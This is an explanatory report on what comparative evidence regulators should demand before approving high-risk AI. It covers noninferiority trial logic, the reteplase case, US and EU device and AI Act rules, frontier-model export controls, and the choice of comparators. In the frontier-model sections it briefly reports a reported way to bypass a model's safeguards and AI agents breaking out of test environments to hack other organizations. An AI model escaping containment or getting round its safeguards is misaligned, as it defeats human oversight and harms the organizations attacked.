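# What comparative evidence regulators should demand before approving high-risk AI

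## How a comparison with an existing treatment proves a claim

Comparative evidence shows how a new product performs against something people already use. Drug regulators assess it routinely. When a disease already has a good treatment, a company often tests its new drug against the existing one, and the regulator must decide how close the results have to be, and how sure of them it has to be, before the new drug goes on sale. Regulators of high-risk AI, meaning AI whose failure or misuse could seriously harm health, safety or rights, face a similar decision. Software that reads chest X-rays, for example, would take over work that radiologists or older programs already do, so its regulator must decide how much worse than them it may perform and what would count as proof.

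Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. The main American text, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises companies on trials meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The method is easiest to follow in drug trials, its original setting.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

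A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and in US drug law that is the applicant. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued in June, restates the statutory rule that the applicant must supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that the drug works. The agency does not have to show that the drug fails. If the company's trial was too small to show whether the drug works, the drug stays off the market, even if it would have helped people.

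Statisticians build the same rule into a test through the null hypothesis, the statement that stands unless the data make it untenable. Take the simplest trial, in which doctors assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. Write T for the average result on the test drug and P for the average result on placebo, with higher numbers better. The superiority hypotheses are:

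- Null: T − P ≤ 0 (the drug does nothing, or does harm)
- Alternative: T − P > 0 (the drug does better than placebo)

Superiority is a finding that the new product is better than its comparator, here the placebo. A trial only estimates the difference between them, because a different group of patients would have produced a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true difference in about 95 trials out of 100. In most cases, the company has shown superiority if the lower end of the interval is above zero. Half of the remaining 5% of ranges lie too high, so a drug with no effect passes about one time in forty.

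In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a measured benefit of 2 units, but the confidence interval extends below zero. The FDA concludes that the company has not shown the drug to be effective, as it does for a drug with a measured benefit of zero. The first result may encourage the company to run a larger trial, but it is not enough for approval.

People often misuse this test when they compare two active drugs. They take "the two drugs are equally good" as the null hypothesis, fail to reject it, and report "no significant difference" as though the trial had shown this hypothesis to be true. But small trials rarely reject a null hypothesis, even a false one. In an FDA example, an existing drug cures an imaginary disease in 40% of patients and placebo cures it in 30%. Suppose a company gives the old drug to 100 of these patients and the new drug to another 100, and 40 recover in each group.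 The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.6 percentage points in favor of the old drug to 13.6 points in favor of the new one. A drug with a cure rate 13.6 points below the old drug's would do worse than placebo, so the data are compatible with the new drug being useless.

So a regulator who accepts "no significant difference" shifts the burden of proof to whoever suspects that the new product is worse. This also gives the company a reason to collect as little data as possible, since most pairs of drugs would pass with ten patients in each group.

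### Turning the null hypothesis around

The noninferiority test puts the burden back on the applicant. Its null hypothesis is that the new product is worse than the old one by an unacceptable amount, and the company has to refute that:

- Null: C − T ≥ M (the new drug falls short by M or more)
- Alternative: C − T < M (the new drug falls short by less than M, or does not fall short)

C is the average result on the active comparator, an existing treatment, system or practice of known effect that the company tests the new one against. In the imaginary disease, the comparator is the old drug with the 40% cure rate. M is the margin, the shortfall that the test must rule out, and the company has to set it before the trial begins.

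The decision now depends on the upper end of the confidence interval for C − T, which is roughly the worst shortfall consistent with the data. If the upper end is below M, the margin fixed in advance, the company has shown noninferiority, meaning that the new product is not worse than its comparator by more than M. If the upper end is M or higher, the null hypothesis is not rejected and the company has failed to show noninferiority, however good the measured average looks.

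Two quantities govern the choice of M. The first, M1, is the whole effect that the trial's designers assume the comparator has in the new trial, usually a cautious estimate from past trials. For the imaginary disease M1 is 10 points, the gap between 40% and 30%. Its importance comes from a line of arithmetic. The new trial has no placebo group, but

T − P = (C − P) − (C − T).

If the comparator beats placebo by at least M1, and the new drug falls short of the comparator by less than M1, then the right-hand side is greater than zero, which means the new drug beats placebo even though nobody in the trial received one.

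M2 is the largest loss of the comparator's effect that the regulator, on clinical advice, judges acceptable. A regulator who wants the new drug to keep at least half of a 10-point benefit sets M2 at 5 points. Unlike M1, which is an estimate, M2 is a judgment, but it can never be larger than M1. A drug that lost 12 points of a 10-point benefit would be worse than placebo, even if every doctor considered 12 points a trivial loss.

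Here is how four possible trials of the imaginary disease would come out, with M1 at 10 points and M2 at 5:

| Patients in each group | Cured on old drug / new drug | 95% interval for C − T, in points | Rules out M1? | Rules out M2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% / 40% | −13.6 to 13.6 | No | No |
| 400 | 40% / 40% | −6.8 to 6.8 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 40% / 40% | −4.3 to 4.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 40% / 38% | 0.6 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |

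The first three trials have the same cure rates but lead to three different conclusions, only because they provide different amounts of evidence. With 400 patients in each group, the company can show that its drug has some effect, but not that it keeps half of the old drug's effect.

In the last row, the whole interval lies above zero, so the new drug is demonstrably worse than the old one, yet it still passes. The method allows this, and the FDA includes such a case among its illustrations. "Noninferior" is a technical term, and a press release that reports it as "just as good" misstates the result.

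If the interval for C − T had been entirely below zero, the company would have shown superiority. The FDA lets companies draw that stronger conclusion from a trial they planned as a noninferiority trial. It does not let a company that fails to show superiority claim noninferiority by choosing a margin after seeing the data. A company that has seen the results can always choose a margin just beyond the end of the interval. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, is nearly as strict. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes switching from superiority to noninferiority as rarely acceptable once a trial has started.

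### Why regulators accept the design, and what it takes on trust

A placebo group would make all of this simpler. Regulators do without one mainly because it would be unethical to withhold an effective treatment from half of the patients when it prevents death or irreversible injury. The FDA takes this principle from E10, a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. E10 allows exceptions, such as when the standard treatment is so toxic that many patients refuse it. It also generally accepts placebo when patients risk only discomfort, provided that they know about the alternatives and nobody pressures them.

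The ethical reason also explains why M2 is usually smaller than M1. If it is wrong to deny trial patients the old drug's benefit, it is hard to defend approving a new drug that lacks most of that benefit.

A noninferiority result, however, depends on C − P, the comparator's advantage over placebo, which the trial doesn't measure. When a well-run trial shows superiority, by contrast, the FDA considers the result interpretable without information from outside the trial. If the comparator happened to have no effect in a noninferiority trial, a new drug that also had no effect would match it, and the company could show noninferiority for a worthless product. The FDA has acknowledged in its regulations since 1985, and again in its draft of June 2026, that a finding of noninferiority could mean either that both drugs work or that neither does.

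In the bad case, the trial lacks assay sensitivity, which is the ability to detect a difference of a specified size if there is one. If most of the patients in a trial of two antibiotics turn out to have colds, nearly everyone in both groups will recover, as they would have with no antibiotic, so the trial can't distinguish a good antibiotic from a bad one. Even well-designed trials of treatments for depression, insomnia or pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, and the FDA warns that noninferiority trials in these areas may be uninformative. The problem also occurs with hard outcomes. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no effect, although the other trials all favored the drug.

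A trial can also go wrong because conditions have changed since the old trials that M1 comes from. Anyone who uses M1 is making the constancy assumption, which is that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drug, repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure in trials that added them to the treatments of the time. Two more kinds of drug have since become standard for the same patients. The FDA concedes that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have their old effect when added to the newer drugs, so a margin based on the old trials could be too generous.

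Constancy is the weakest part of the argument because no statistic measures the uncertainty about it. The FDA treats the uncertainty in the old and new trials as mostly statistical, which confidence intervals can express, but calls the uncertainty about constancy "largely unquantifiable". The EMA makes a related point about the usual 2.5% error rate, which is the risk of wrongly declaring noninferiority *given the margin*. The risk of wrongly concluding that the drug beats placebo also depends on whether the margin was right.

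If patients stop taking their pills, staff hand out the wrong treatment or doctors measure the outcome badly, the two groups in a trial tend to look more alike than they should. In a superiority trial, these errors hurt the company, so it has every reason to prevent them. In a noninferiority trial, they can make a treatment pass when it should have failed, and the FDA notes that analysts usually cannot correct for them afterwards.

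A last danger is biocreep, the gradual decline that follows when regulators approve each new product as not much worse than the one before. In the earlier example of a disease with a 40% cure rate and a 5-point margin, a second drug that cures 36% can pass against the first, given a large enough trial. A third that cures 32% can then pass against the second, and a fourth that cures 28% can pass against the third. The fourth drug does worse than placebo, even if every trial measures its results correctly. The mistake is reusing the 5-point margin when the comparator's own effect has shrunk to 6 points and then to 2. The FDA's insistence on a comparator with a well-defined effect, preferably from placebo-controlled trials, gives some protection, because the second and third drugs were never tested against a placebo.

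### A worked case: reteplase

Reteplase dissolves blood clots, and its maker wanted approval to treat heart attacks with it. An older clot-dissolving drug, streptokinase, already saved lives, so a placebo trial was not an option. The FDA explains the reasoning that led to reteplase's approval.

Analysts first pooled all the available placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. On average, the drug had cut mortality by 2.6 percentage points. To be cautious, they set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval.

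The next step was a clinical decision that the maker of a new drug of this kind should rule out the loss of more than half of streptokinase's benefit. Half of 2.1 is 1.05, so M2 was 1.05 percentage points. A loss of benefit here means extra deaths, so the company had to show that mortality was not 1.05 points or more higher on reteplase than on streptokinase.

The company's trial, INJECT, compared the two drugs directly. Its confidence interval excluded an increase of 1.05 points, and the agency approved reteplase. The interval was one-sided and allowed an error rate of one in twenty, which is somewhat more lenient than the usual one in forty.

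If streptokinase still saved at least 21 lives per 1,000 patients during INJECT, and reteplase lost fewer than 10.5 of those, then reteplase saved more than 10.5 lives per 1,000 compared with no clot-dissolving treatment, which is solid evidence that it works. Under the same rule, the agency was also willing to approve reteplase without ruling out about ten more deaths per 1,000 patients than with streptokinase, though nobody had shown that those deaths would occur. A margin is the amount of possible loss a regulator will accept, and it is better expressed in deaths than in percentages.

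An existing drug may also save fewer lives than it did in earlier trials if general care has since improved. In the streptokinase trials, mortality among placebo patients had been falling over time as care improved. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of deaths. If 130 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die, it saves 26. If only 80 would die, it saves 16, which is fewer than the 21 assumed in setting the margin. The FDA saw this problem and expressed the margins for later drugs of this type as a ratio of death rates, because the proportional benefit appeared more stable than the absolute one.

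### What a pass proves

According to the FDA, a successful noninferiority trial shows that the new drug is effective, "not that it is as effective as the active comparator". The comparator mostly stands in for the missing placebo.

The EMA distinguishes absolute efficacy from relative efficacy, two claims that people confuse. Absolute efficacy means that the drug beats placebo or no treatment, which is what a noninferiority comparison typically aims to show. Relative efficacy means that the drug is not worse than the comparator by more than a clinically acceptable amount, which matters most where a loss of benefit would cause serious or irreversible harm. Proving relative efficacy normally requires a narrower margin and therefore more patients. The distinction also applies to AI. If software is to replace competent radiologists, evidence that using it is better than leaving X-rays unread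 offers little reassurance.

The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and expressly gives no recommendations on using noninferiority trials to evaluate safety. The reteplase trial counted deaths as a measure of effectiveness, not safety, because the drug was meant to prevent them. A company that wanted to show that its drug caused no more bleeding than the old one would need a different test with a different limit. The EMA's draft covers that kind of test, under the name of noninferior safety, and asks for a margin that reflects an acceptable increase in risk.

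The FDA's 2026 draft explains that, under US law, the agency can approve an effective drug only if it also finds that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The European draft is the one substantial revision under way. It would replace two EMA texts, from 2000 and 2005, and was open for comments until May 31, 2026. In August the EMA's status page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still listed it as a draft. In the United States, the 2016 guidance remains the final version. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the texts its drug center planned for the year, included no revision of the 2016 guidance. The June draft on substantial evidence still refers companies to that guidance and to the May 2001 version of E10. However, the ICH decided in May 2025 to write a new guideline on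 comparative efficacy studies, Eglovitch (2025) reported in *ICH announces new topics, draft guidelines for consultation*.

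## What approval rules for AI require today

The maker of reteplase knew which drug it had to compare reteplase with and how many extra deaths its trial had to rule out. The rules for selling AI in the United States or the European Union seldom give companies both pieces of information. Most specify no comparator, or specify one without setting a limit on how much worse the new product may be. The clearest exceptions are US requirements for particular types of medical device.

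### US devices with a predecessor

Software that checks mammograms for tumors is a medical device under US law, and the FDA reviews it under different standards from those for drugs. Most AI devices reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, as the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) restates.

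Under the statute, a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If the technological characteristics differ, the company must submit evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A tumor detector built on a neural network can therefore rely on an older program with hand-written rules, if it does the same job and the company's tests show that it does the job equally well.

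The applicant therefore bears the burden of proof, as in drug law, and there is a comparator, but the statute specifies no noninferiority margin. Read literally, "as safe and effective" means a margin of zero, which makes a noninferiority test the same as a superiority test. A device exactly as good as its predicate would pass that test about one time in forty. The FDA clears a far larger share of devices than that, so its reviewers must be tolerating some doubt about whether the new device is slightly worse, and the statute does not set how much doubt is acceptable.

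When a device's technology differs from its predicate's, the FDA weighs changes in benefit against changes in risk. A device with somewhat more risk than its predicate can still pass if it also offers more benefit. This is a sensible way to assess a detector that finds more tumors but also raises more false alarms, though two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same device.

The predicate is also a weaker comparator than the FDA would accept in a drug trial. It must be legally on the market, but it need not be the best device available, and devices sold before the device law of May 1976 can still qualify. Its effect may never have been measured in a controlled trial, so M1, the effect a noninferiority trial assumes its comparator has, may be unknown.

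RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, says companies benefit because they can rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence. It also cites metal-on-metal hip implants, where failure to appreciate how new versions differed from old ones had disastrous results for patients. Each cleared device can become the predicate for the next, so small declines in performance can accumulate over successive devices, a problem known as biocreep.

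### US devices without one

A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. It must show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, but it doesn't have to test the device against a comparator. The FDA can rely on the general rules for all devices, such as those on manufacturing quality, and can add "special controls" for the new type.

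In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker tested it on about 900 patients in primary care and checked its answers against expert graders who had more detailed images. The software caught about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The test didn't compare its accuracy with that of the eye specialists who might otherwise have examined the same patients, because the graders were used to establish the correct diagnoses, not to represent ordinary care.

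The highest-risk devices, including many that sustain life, need premarket approval. The standard is again a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but the company usually has to run clinical trials and cannot rely on the device's similarity to one the FDA has already approved. Under the FDA's regulations, the probable benefits must outweigh the probable risks, and the device must give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. A well-controlled study under these regulations compares the device with a control, which can be no treatment, a placebo, another active treatment or the records of earlier patients. The applicant proposes which control to use, and any margin goes into that trial's protocol.

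### Where US rules do contain a test

Special controls are more specific because the FDA writes them for one type of device at a time. Later companies that use the 510(k) route for that type must also meet them, so the De Novo decision on the first device can set the evidence requirement for all later ones.

One set of approval rules covers software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion is cancerous. The rules require the company to show that people reading the images perform better with the software than the same kind of reader does without it. Even an improvement too small to matter to patients could meet this superiority requirement.

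Another set covers integrated continuous glucose monitors, which are body-worn sensors that can send their readings to an automated insulin pump. The FDA wrote numerical accuracy requirements into this regulation. Of the readings below 70 milligrams per deciliter, more than 85% must be within 15 milligrams per deciliter of the corresponding blood measurement. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must exceed 85%, not just the observed percentage. Separate thresholds apply to higher readings and to large errors.

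Unlike the general device standards, the glucose rule sets a limit on error that every applicant can read before starting a study. The rule is not specific to AI, and it compares a monitor's readings with the true value, not with an older monitor's readings.

### Clinical evaluation in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2017, requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, in which they gather and assess clinical data to show that the device performs as intended and that its risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits. Manufacturers specify how much clinical evidence is necessary and must justify that choice.

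The evaluation must consider the alternative treatments currently available, and the manufacturer's plan must list the parameters for deciding whether the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable in light of the "state of the art in medicine". For an X-ray program, the state of the art presumably includes both competent radiologists and rival programs, but the regulation does not specify which of them the program must match, or how closely.

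A manufacturer can also use clinical data from an equivalent device. The two devices must be similar enough in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that there would be "no clinically significant difference" in safety and clinical performance. This is close to the idea behind M2, but it sets no numerical limit. Unlike a 510(k) applicant, the manufacturer may only use the other device's data and must still show that its own device has an acceptable balance of benefit and risk.

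A notified body checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies are independent, often commercial organizations that national authorities designate to assess products. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires this check.

### The EU AI Act: thresholds that developers choose

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a legal category of high-risk systems that is narrower than high-risk AI as a whole. It covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law. It also covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

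A company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, which the Act calls a provider, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and reduce the remaining risks to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and how it was measured in the instructions for use.

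The duty to define thresholds beforehand resembles the drug regulators' rule that a company must set its margin before the trial. But the AI provider chooses the threshold and need not relate it to the performance of existing methods. For example, a company selling software to screen job applications might set a threshold of 80% agreement with an expert panel and score 82%. If the recruiters whom the software replaces would have scored 90%, the software meets the threshold while making nearly twice as many errors as they would. The duties on testing and accuracy do not require the company to compare the software with the recruiters.

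Who checks depends on the use. Annex III has eight areas, and in seven of them providers assess their own systems, with no notified body involved:

- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body to do the assessment. For AI in regulated products, whoever assesses the product under existing law also checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

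Self-assessment shifts the risk of inconclusive evidence from the provider to the people its system affects. A drug company with an inconclusive trial has to persuade the FDA, whereas a provider of hiring software judges its own evidence and signs a declaration that the system conforms to the law. National authorities can examine the documents and order corrections, but by the time they do, the software may already have rejected many applicants.

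None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The starting date for the uses in Annex III moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reported. The date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The amendment's preamble cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national assessment bodies as reasons for the change. Common metrics, or even numerical thresholds, are most likely to appear in those standards. The preamble also states that the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. For medical software, approval could then depend more on clinical evaluation.

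### Frontier models in the United States

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. They have no single intended use, so they don't fit easily into rules for products. The US government has instead focused on what these models might enable attackers to do.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and it expressly does not authorize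 a licensing requirement.

The order therefore sets a threshold for which models receive attention, but no threshold for approving them. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether officials compare a new model with earlier models, with human hackers or with nothing. The government finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused in November to hand over key documents that a nonprofit had sought in a lawsuit, despite an earlier agreement.

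Another weakness is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch errors and proposes that federally funded research centers assess the work.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. It told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that another US company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both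 models off for everyone.

The department relied on a statute covering emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about "unacceptable risk of diversion" to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and remote access to it as an export. An Anthropic customer has challenged the directive in court. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies did not review the decision beforehand, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress the review was unnecessary.

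The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had meanwhile added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

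The legal test does not require the before-and-after comparison that this sequence implies. It also does not require an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, such as what attackers could already do with other tools. A developer could not work out from the rule what evidence would get a restriction lifted.

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on June 26, and it reportedly received clearance for a wide launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without published rules. The center is an advocacy group and a sharp critic of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. The evidence best supports its claim that developers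 need the government's goodwill and have no public standard to meet, whether or not "licensing" is the right word.

### Frontier models in the European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the July amendment did not postpone their enforcement. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). All providers must document their models. Those whose models may pose "systemic" risks must also address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

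The Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider solely for refusing to supply information.

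Despite these strong powers, a provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and the Commission must establish a breach before imposing a fine. If the evidence about a model's danger is inconclusive, the model normally stays on the market.

The EU AI Act contains one comparison between models. A model has "high-impact capabilities", the basis for the systemic-risk category, if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This comparison determines the provider's duties, not whether the model is safe enough. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds a test of whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

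The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. So far the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model at that stage, when evidence about it would be most useful.

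### How far the comparisons go

Only three of the eight sets of rules provide for comparing a device with an existing product or treatment as part of the case for approval: the 510(k) route, premarket approval and European clinical evaluation. None has a general numerical margin. The numbers for glucose monitors and the superiority test for cancer software are exceptions, but each covers only one type of device.

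Statutes need not set the margin themselves. US drug law doesn't, and no single figure would suit everything from thermometers to pacemakers. The FDA derived reteplase's 1.05-point margin by applying a method to the evidence on one older drug. Most AI rules lack an equivalent requirement to name the comparator, derive a margin from its known performance and defend both before testing begins. The table gives the general rule in each regime.

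| Regime | Who must show what | Comparator | Stated margin | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) | Company: device is substantially equivalent | A legally marketed predicate | None | FDA |
| US De Novo | Company: reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | None required; special controls may name one | None in general; special controls may set figures | FDA |
| US premarket approval | Company: reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from trials | A control suited to the study | None; any margin is in the trial protocol | FDA |
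| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer: device performs as intended, with acceptable risks | State of the art and available alternatives; sometimes an equivalent device | "No clinically significant difference" when using an equivalent device's data | Notified body, except for most lowest-risk devices |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider: acceptable remaining risk and appropriate accuracy | None | None; provider sets its own thresholds | Provider itself for most Annex III uses; otherwise usually a notified body |
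| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody has to prove safety; developers may offer access | None public | None public | NSA and other agencies |
| US export controls of June 2026 | Anthropic needed a license for foreign access | None | None; "unacceptable risk" | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider: has met its duties, including reducing any systemic risks | None required for release | None | AI Office, usually after release |

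## Choosing the comparator and the outcome to measure

Before a regulator can set a margin, someone has to decide which alternative the developer must test the new AI against and what the test will measure. A developer who can choose a weak comparator, or a measure on which its product happens to do well, can pass an honestly run test with a poor product.

### Five possible comparators

For software that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, the easiest comparator to beat is no AI, meaning whatever would happen if nobody used the software. In a remote clinic with no radiologist, the X-rays might go unread. Software that beats this comparator is better than nothing, which is roughly what a placebo-controlled trial shows for a drug. But the developer could run its trial in remote clinics and then sell the software to city hospitals, where the software would replace radiologists who read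 X-rays much better. A regulator can accept this comparator if the approval covers only places where X-rays would otherwise go unread.

For software that assists people, "no AI" means the same people working without it. The FDA describes a similar "add-on" trial for new kinds of drug, in which patients stay on the established treatment and also receive either the new drug or a placebo. If the software passes, the trial shows that people do better with it than without it, but not that the software could do the job alone.

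The average practitioner is usually harder to beat. If the software matches the average radiologist, replacing radiologists with it should leave the number of missed tumors about the same. But the software may miss different tumors, and a flaw in widely sold software affects every hospital that uses it, while one radiologist's blind spot affects only that radiologist's patients. The average also depends on who is tested and under what conditions. A developer can lower it by recruiting trainees, or by giving experienced radiologists ten seconds per image and no patient history.

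Comparing software with competent practitioners, meaning those who do the job to the standard their profession expects, leaves out people who are exhausted, careless or badly trained. Software that passes meets the standard a hospital sets for its own staff. However, a developer who decides who counts as competent can choose people the software will beat. Defining competence by a qualification that someone else awards makes this harder.

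If good software is already on sale, the comparator can be the best system in use. Passing the test then shows that hospitals would lose little or nothing by switching to the new system. A developer would prefer to test against a weaker rival, or against an old version of the best system. But for a class of related drugs whose effects differ considerably, the FDA suggests that it may be reasonable to use the drug with the largest effect as the comparator. For software, the regulator might also have to make the owner of the best system give a competitor access to it.

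The last possible comparator is practitioners working with an approved AI. Once radiologists routinely use approved software, a patient who gets the new program instead loses both the radiologist and the old software. The new program can match the old software and still do worse than a radiologist using that software. A developer could weaken this comparison by recruiting radiologists who have never used the approved software and therefore ignore its warnings or accept all of them.

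In most cases, the right comparator is whatever the affected people would otherwise get. Arguably, the standard should be stricter when mistakes can kill. The FDA quotes a 1995 US policy that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is dangerously contagious. By that reasoning, a regulator would require the X-ray software to match competent radiologists even if many hospitals have worse ones. The regulator would then reject software that is better than the worse radiologists but not as good as competent ones, although it would help patients in the worse hospitals. Approving it only for those hospitals would help, but it is much harder to check how good a hospital's radiologists are than whether it has any.

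### Which comparators have a known effect

The FDA requires the active comparator in a noninferiority trial to be "a drug whose effect is well-defined", preferably from earlier trials against placebo. Few human comparators meet this rule if regulators read it strictly. Radiologists differ from one another, and the same radiologist may do worse at the end of a night shift, whereas a drug is chemically the same in every hospital. Researchers are also unlikely to run the equivalent of a placebo trial, in which half of the patients' X-rays would go unread. They can measure radiologists' accuracy, such as the share of tumors found, but this is not the same as the effect on patients' health.

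The trial of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, gives a rival program definite accuracy figures to match in similar patients. But those figures show how many cases the program finds, not how many people keep their sight because of it. Under the 510(k) route, the effect of the predicate (the existing device a new one is compared with) may never have been measured.

One advantage of software tests over drug trials is that radiologists, the old program and the new program can all read the same stored X-rays, whereas researchers can't test two drugs separately on the same heart attack. A regulator can therefore require the developer to measure the comparator's accuracy in the new test rather than rely on results from earlier tests.

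The developer must then report everyone's results. The FDA warns that analysts who leave out a past trial in which the comparator had no effect can overestimate the comparator's effect and set too generous a margin. When the comparator is a group of people in the same test, the developer will be tempted to drop the best performers, because that makes the group easier to match.

### How researchers should test people

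A human baseline is people's performance on a test that is also given to an AI. Reports on AI often include one, but they seldom describe it well enough for a regulator to judge it. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people perform on questions about images, includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline. Of those, just one stated a time limit for the people tested, and just one stated their screen resolution. Without a stated time limit, a regulator cannot tell whether the AI beat people working under normal conditions or people in a hurry.

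In 2025, Wei and colleagues wrote *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists it among other guidance on evaluating AI.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says a report should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. The report should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Researchers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

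A regulator could adopt this list almost unchanged for X-ray software, but it also has to set minimums for how many people take part in the baseline, how experienced they are and how much time they get. Otherwise, a developer could test its software against six medical students, report every detail and still have a useless baseline.

### Two rules from transport

Transport regulators have used both existing systems and human beings as comparators for complex systems. Railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Under this rule, the developer of a new system chooses an equivalent existing system as a reference and shows that the new one is at least as safe overall.

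A 2003 French decree made a closely related rule, GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), compulsory for urban guided transport, such as metros and trams. A later decree kept the principle. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), published by STRMTG, the French government's technical service for this kind of transport, explains it to the industry. In an earlier guide, STRMTG applied the term "system" to anything from a complete transport system to a single component.

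The word "overall" allows developers to offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. A driverless metro could injure more passengers at the doors, for example, if it prevented enough collisions to keep the total risk no higher. The rule also becomes stricter as safer systems enter service, provided that developers must use a recent system as the reference and can't choose an old one that is easier to match.

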